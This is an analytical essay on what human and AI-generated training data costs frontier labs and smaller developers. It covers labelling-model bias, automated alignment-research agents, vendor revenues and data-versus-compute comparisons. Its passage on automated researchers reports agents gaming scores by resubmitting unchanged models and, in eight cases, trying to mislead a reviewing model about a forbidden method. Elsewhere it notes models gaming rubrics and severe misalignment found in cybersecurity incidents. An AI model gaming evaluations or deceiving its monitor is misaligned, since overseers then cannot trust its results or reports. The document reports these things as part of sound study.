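Some labelling models learned their judgement partly from people. GPT-4 could score UltraFeedback's answers because OpenAI had already trained it with human feedback. Anyone who uses those scores benefits from labour that OpenAI bought, so they save money, but the first laboratory to do the work does not. However, a labelling model doesn't always need that training. Bai and colleagues mostly used a pretrained model with a few worked examples, and Lee and colleagues used a version of PaLM 2 that had been trained to follow instructions but had never been through reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues' method also worked when the labelling model was no larger than the model being trained. People preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised fine-tuned model's 68%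 of the time, compared with 71% when the labelling model was larger.

Bias is a more serious concern. Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 the same two summaries in both orders. The large version chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, almost always the first, and the smallest version did so in 56%. The researchers averaged the two judgements to cancel this out. This doubled the cost, and the $0.06 figure already includes the increase. Cui and colleagues warn that models may also favour long answers or certain styles. Unlike random mistakes, which tend to average out over thousands of labels, a consistent bias remains, and reinforcement learning will push the chat model to exploit it.

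Human labellers are also biased and inconsistent, so model judges should be compared with them. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, allowing ties, so chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. It was less reliable on reasoning tasks such as code and mathematics. There it marked the researchers' model as the loser more often than the students did, while an expert who worked out the correct answers got results close to the students'. A model judge is therefore least trustworthy on problems it can't solve, which are also the ones where a laboratory most needs help.

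Contracts can also limit the savings. A company that wants to sell a chatbot trained on GPT-4's scores may face the same licensing problem Databricks had with its first Dolly model. It can instead use its own model as the judge, or an open model whose licence allows this. Lee and colleagues' result with a small labelling model suggests the loss in quality could be modest, at least for summaries.

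Most professional work has no answer that a program can check. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the current response, in which models grade answers against rubrics. This removes most of the human grading, but laboratories still need experts to write the rubrics, because a model that could write them reliably would probably not need the training. Laboratories' spending on experts has continued to grow, as the next section describes.

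### Automated alignment researchers

Models can now do some of the researchers' work in addition to the labellers'. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce faults such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger study from Anthropic that covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

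For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program tested the model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents shared their results on a forum. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and about three-quarters of their methods used the small model's own outputs as training data.

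The score was the share of the remaining gap to perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which scores uneven progress lower than an ordinary average would. Closing 75% of the gap on one benchmark and 12% on another gives 30%, compared with about 44% for an ordinary average. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

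According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the faults. If each of their 30 ideas took the full eight hours allowed, their pay came to $36,000. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 per fault, excluding the cost of the chips. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

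Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Each person had one attempt and couldn't test their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In its summary, Anthropic also compares the agents, who closed 85% of the deception gap, with people, who closed 20%, but the figure for people is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

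In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Anthropic calls this about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the production procedure would use around 36 million, which is a rare indication of its size. The 2,400 examples could not replace all of that data, because the early version had already received some alignment training and the test covered only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

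The agents also needed supervision. Another model reviewed their work and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, and the methods may have damaged abilities that they didn't check. People chose the ten faults, and researchers had already built the public benchmarks.

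Tests can miss serious problems, too. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admits that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution. An automated researcher could now train a model to do better on that exercise, but only because people learned from the incidents what to test for.

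## What the labour costs and why few organisations can match it

Laboratories have kept buying more human work even though models can now make many labels for a few cents. Evidence of what they pay comes mostly from vendors' revenue, leaked forecasts and a few stock-market filings.

### What the vendors earn

Mercor's revenue is the best documented. The Information reported that the company billed $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, which puts the 2025 total at about $361 million. According to 茄子, Mercor's revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year, and the company told investors that the annual rate would reach $2.8 billion by December. A two-thirds share of $2 billion a year would give contractors about $3.7 million a day, which is consistent with the more than $4 million a day that The Star reported for August.

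Makers of foundation models paid about 91% of the half-year total, or $559 million. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it could lose much of its income if one of them found another supplier or hired its own experts. It forecasts that AI start-ups and large companies in other industries will together bring in more revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share will fall below a third by 2030. Mercor made these forecasts while trying to raise $500 million, so it had a reason to make its future look less risky.

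The latest revenue figures for Scale AI are from 2024, and they disagree. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, cite a Bloomberg report of about $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put the figure above $1.4 billion. The higher figure may be the last month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which could explain some of the gap because a growing company earns more in its last month than in its earlier ones. Scale expected $2 billion in revenue in 2025, but several of its largest customers mostly stopped using it that year, so the forecast is a poor guide to the actual total. Surge AI is privately owned and doesn't publish its revenue.

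Some of Mercor's growth probably came from the customers who left Scale. Total spending on human data has therefore risen more slowly than Mercor's revenue.

### What laboratories planned to spend

The only forecast of OpenAI's data costs with a clear origin is old. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* relays The Information's account of internal documents. OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on acquiring training data "this year", falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade.

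The $500 million almost certainly belongs to 2024, although PC Gamer treats the documents as recent. PC Gamer gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as about $4 billion and its cash burn as $340 million over half a year, but neither figure fits 2025. Audited accounts cited in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* show revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, reports that OpenAI burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

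That is about 6% of the $7.81 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development (R&D) in 2024. "Acquiring training data" may also include licences for books and news articles, in which case the labellers' share was smaller. OpenAI made the forecast before laboratories began hiring professionals on today's scale, and its expectation that costs would fall now looks doubtful.

Zitron gives no separate data cost for either year. OpenAI's R&D expenses rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, presumably for computing. The remaining $8.59 billion is only a very loose upper limit on data spending, because it also had to cover researchers' pay and other suppliers.

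Anthropic's spending is also uncertain. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. The venture capital firm Wing estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments. Anthropic may have bought less than it discussed, or its spending may have risen quickly after Wing made the estimate.

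A billion dollars would be a modest expense for Anthropic by 2026. It earned $11.6 billion between April and June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, or about a billion dollars every eight days. A billion dollars is also small beside laboratories' computing budgets. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* says OpenAI's training costs could reach $19 billion in 2026.

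The Hindustan Times figures come from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on 26 October. A company files this document before selling shares to the American public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, lists the company's main costs as serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Neither article gives a cost for human data. That cost most likely falls under R&D, where spending on computing would make it hard to see.

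### Whether data costs more than computing

Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. For labelling, they added up the estimated revenue of vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For computing, they added up the reported cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

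The two totals measure different things. A vendor's revenue covers everything its customers bought during the year, including data for failed experiments, for evaluations and for models that were never released to the public. Some of those customers don't build chatbots. Scale's early revenue came mostly from developers of self-driving cars. The computing total includes only the final training run that produced each released model. Zhu and Kang acknowledge in a footnote that they leave out earlier research and the cost of building data centres.

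The labelling total also leaves out some costs, because laboratories employ some labellers directly and hire some contractors without a vendor. But this omission is probably much smaller than the one in the computing total.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on serving customers. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, but the second figure was only one year's share of a cost that the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion of research computing in 2024. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September, so they include a projection for the last three months of the year.

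GPT-4o's final training run was a tiny part of OpenAI's spending on R&D computing. Epoch estimates that it took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the run cost between $14 million and $69 million, or at most 1.4% of the total. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $430 million at the middle of Epoch's ranges for chips and training time, which is still less than a tenth of the total.

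Vendors would have needed $15.5 billion in revenue for labelling to cost 3.1 times as much as OpenAI's R&D computing. That is eleven times the higher estimate of Scale's revenue, and the figure counts only OpenAI's computing. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of R&D computing at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, as they did at OpenAI.

Zhu and Kang's comparison makes more sense for a developer copying a method that someone else has worked out, because that developer needs the data and the final run but can skip most of the experiments. One of their examples is SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. It needed only $360 of computing and 600 high-quality annotations, which they price at $60,000, or 167 times the cost of the computing. Another, MiniMax-M1, needed about $500,000 of computing and roughly 140,000 samples. At $100 per sample, human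 labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing.

The $100 is a guess, although Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than computing if the true figure were $10. MiniMax may also have obtained many samples without paying anyone to write them. It spent a total of $142 million on R&D computing in the first nine months of 2025, about ten times the hypothetical $14 million.

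Another way to compare the costs is to look at a single RL task. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates how much computing a laboratory then spends on it:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run.

If the laboratory uses the task in five runs, the computing costs $2,400. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it benefits if laboratories think they are cheap compared with computing. Its token price may also be closer to what customers pay than to what a laboratory spends. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. With a similar margin, Mechanize's $2,400 would fall to $360, and a $1,000 task would cost almost three times as much as the computing.

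The table below brings these comparisons together.

| Case | Human data | Computing | Data as a share of computing |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Zhu and Kang's estimate for 2024 | Vendors' whole revenue | Final training runs only | 310% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $500 million, forecast | $5 billion, all R&D | 10% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $14 million, hypothetical | $142 million, all R&D | 10% |
| One RL task, by Mechanize's estimate | $200 to $2,000 | $2,400 | 8% to 83% |
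| Mercor's sales and Anthropic's computing, first half of 2026 | $614 million | $8.95 billion | 7% |

The last row compares Mercor's sales to all its customers with the computing bill of one customer, Anthropic. The sales figure overstates what Anthropic paid Mercor but leaves out Anthropic's other vendors and contractors. Still, Anthropic would have had to spend nearly 15 times Mercor's total sales on data to match its computing bill. Excluding the computing used to serve customers, at least $5.93 billion of that bill was for training, research and internal use, and Mercor's sales were about 10% of that amount.

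Computing costs are also rising about as fast as Mercor's revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If Mercor reaches its revenue target of $2.8 billion a year by December, that will again be about 7% of Anthropic's annual rate of computing spending.

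Zhu and Kang also claim that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They say the growth is largely due to Mercor and don't expect it to continue. But the 88-fold figure can't be right for total spending. If Scale earned $870 million in 2024 and Mercor earned $100 million, 88-fold growth would mean that they earned only $11 million together in 2023. Lambert estimated that Meta spent about $8 million that year on comparisons for Llama 2 alone.

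Averaging the vendors' growth rates could produce a number like 88. Suppose Scale's revenue doubled from $435 million to $870 million while Mercor's rose from $1 million to $100 million. The two growth rates average 51-fold, but combined revenue grew only 2.2-fold. But Zhu and Kang describe comparing totals, so it isn't clear how they got their figure.

### What $100 million would mean to a smaller developer

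Experts don't charge less because a buyer is small, so smaller companies find it harder to spend on this scale. MiniMax and Z.ai show how much harder. Both sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, which Epoch AI divided into the categories below.

| Millions of dollars | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first six months of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
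| R&D computing | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Everything else | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 |

Epoch's breakdown has no separate category for human data. If payments to data vendors fall under "everything else", MiniMax paid them at most $86 million and Z.ai at most $48 million. The true amounts are probably far lower, because that category must also cover marketing, offices and other costs. Any labellers on the payroll would appear under staff.

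A $100 million annotation budget would equal about a third of either company's expenses for these periods. If each company kept spending at the same rate for a full year, the budget would be 24% of MiniMax's annual expenses and 16% of Z.ai's. To fund it within the periods shown, MiniMax would have had to cut its R&D computing by 70%, and Z.ai by 55%. Neither company's revenue would have covered it, whereas Anthropic's revenue reached $100 million in less than a day in the second quarter of 2026.

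University researchers have far less to spend. Suppose a research group sets aside $100,000 of a $500,000 grant for expert data, about what Mercor bills its customers every 42 minutes. At $125 an hour, within the range estimated earlier for Mercor's billed rate, the group can buy 800 hours. If each task takes three and a half to eight hours, multiplied by the usual allowance of 1.4, that produces between 71 and 163 tasks. The prices that Barber and Denain collected give a similar range, 50 to 500. The group could make a good test for one profession, or perhaps teach a model one narrow skill, as SkyRL-SQL's 600 annotations did, but it could not cover medicine, law and finance together.

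Small organisations felt the pressure of labelling costs before the recent growth in expert work. Goldman (2024), in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*, interviewed Neal Shah, whose company CareYaya had a grant from Johns Hopkins University to build a trainer for people who care for dementia patients. He said these costs were "eating us alive". They had risen 40% in a year because the work required gerontologists, dementia specialists and experienced caregivers. Shah tried to save money by recruiting healthcare students and professors. That can work well when students know enough to judge the answers, but it would be risky for the hardest cases.

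### Managing experts and designing tasks

A developer that received $100 million could not turn it into good training data straight away. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Someone has to keep the contractors motivated, make sure they aren't using language models to do the job, and confirm that their answers are right. One founder of an RL environment company said that this difficulty, rather than a lack of demand, limited the company's revenue.

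The developer also needs people who know what its model can and can't do, since tasks that are far too easy or too hard teach it nothing. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate will still fail all 64 attempts about 27% of the time, and all 128 about 8% of the time. Checking a task's difficulty therefore takes computing and access to the model as well as an expert.

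The grading must also withstand cheating. In a programming task, the model may find the correct fix in a later version of the same code and copy it. A doctor or lawyer can write an excellent rubric without realising that a model could satisfy it by listing the right keywords. Barber and Denain's interviewees described repeated rounds of testing and correction to close such gaps. They thought long experience with the latest models often mattered more for this work than training in machine learning.

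One laboratory researcher complained that many vendors of training environments use AI to throw together copies of websites that are too faulty to train on. A basic copy costs around $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000. A buyer without the staff to test these environments might not discover the faults until it had wasted a training run.

Large laboratories have other advantages when they design tasks. OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping, and Anthropic with Benchling on biology. These partners know their own software and where a model is likely to make mistakes with it. Developers with many users, such as the coding company Cursor, can also build tasks from what those users do. A new developer has few users to learn from and less to offer a partner. Some companies don't want AI agents on their sites. Amazon blocks most agents and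 has sued Perplexity over its shopping tool.

### Repeat orders and secrecy

Tasks become too easy as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested replacing a task with a harder one once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. So a laboratory has to keep ordering new tasks, much as Meta kept ordering new comparisons for Llama 2. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. A university with a single grant can pay for one round, but it may lose its trained experts before the next grant arrives.

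Large laboratories also pay to keep their data from competitors. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. At that rate, a set of 1,000 tasks that normally costs $1 million would cost $4 million to $5 million. Secrecy is one reason laboratories have started doing more of the work themselves. Doing so also avoids the vendor's margin, and for subjects such as AI research they already employ the experts. A small developer would have to recruit a whole team before it saved any money.

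Secrecy is also why several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale AI after Meta invested in it in 2025. Data orders can reveal what a laboratory is working on. An order for thousands of tax problems, for example, suggests both a planned product and a weakness in the current model. According to Kourabi and Patel, Meta has since absorbed most of Scale.

Meta gained a large data operation but drove away many of the customers who had made it valuable. Those customers could easily find other vendors eager for large contracts. A smaller developer would have found it harder to get a new vendor's attention, particularly if the vendor's other customers were spending millions of dollars each quarter.

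Even Meta continued to use other vendors. According to a report citing WIRED, Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. A laboratory with its own data operation can wait while a vendor fixes its security, but a developer that relies on one vendor has to accept the risk or stop collecting data.

### How smaller developers can still buy data

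Smaller developers also buy in this market. Mercor's customers include newer laboratories such as Reflection AI, which develops open models, and Thinking Machines Lab. Their payments are part of the 91% that comes from foundation-model makers, so the three largest laboratories must account for less than 91%. A researcher at a newer laboratory told Barber and Denain of contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000. At $200 to $2,000 per task, such a contract buys between 150 and 2,500 tasks.

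Newer laboratories also don't need to pay for exclusive rights. If a vendor sells the same tasks to several of them, each pays a quarter or a fifth of the exclusive price. They lose the chance to learn something their competitors can't, but a developer trying to catch up may not mind. Goldman describes a similar arrangement for business data, in which companies use the BeeKeeper AI platform to share experts and data without revealing private records to each other.

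Reuse lowers the cost further. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, and the developer can use each task to train or test several models. The developer can also save a model's successful attempts as demonstrations for SFT, which needs only one good attempt at each task. One founder said that laboratories trailing the frontier are often more interested in these demonstrations than in reinforcement learning, which is hard to run on a large scale.

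A task that has become too easy for the best models may still be hard for a smaller one. Vendors that kept the rights to older tasks could sell them cheaply to developers who are a year or two behind. This wouldn't help a developer overtake the leaders, because it would always be training on problems the leaders had already solved.

Mechanize argues that buying cheap tasks is a false economy, since a bad task wastes the computing that a laboratory spends on it. That is persuasive when each task uses $2,400 of computing. But if a small model makes 16 attempts at a task, using 50,000 tokens each time at $1 per million tokens, the computing costs 80 cents. The model's developer can try thousands of cheap tasks, including ones written by other models, and throw away those that don't help.
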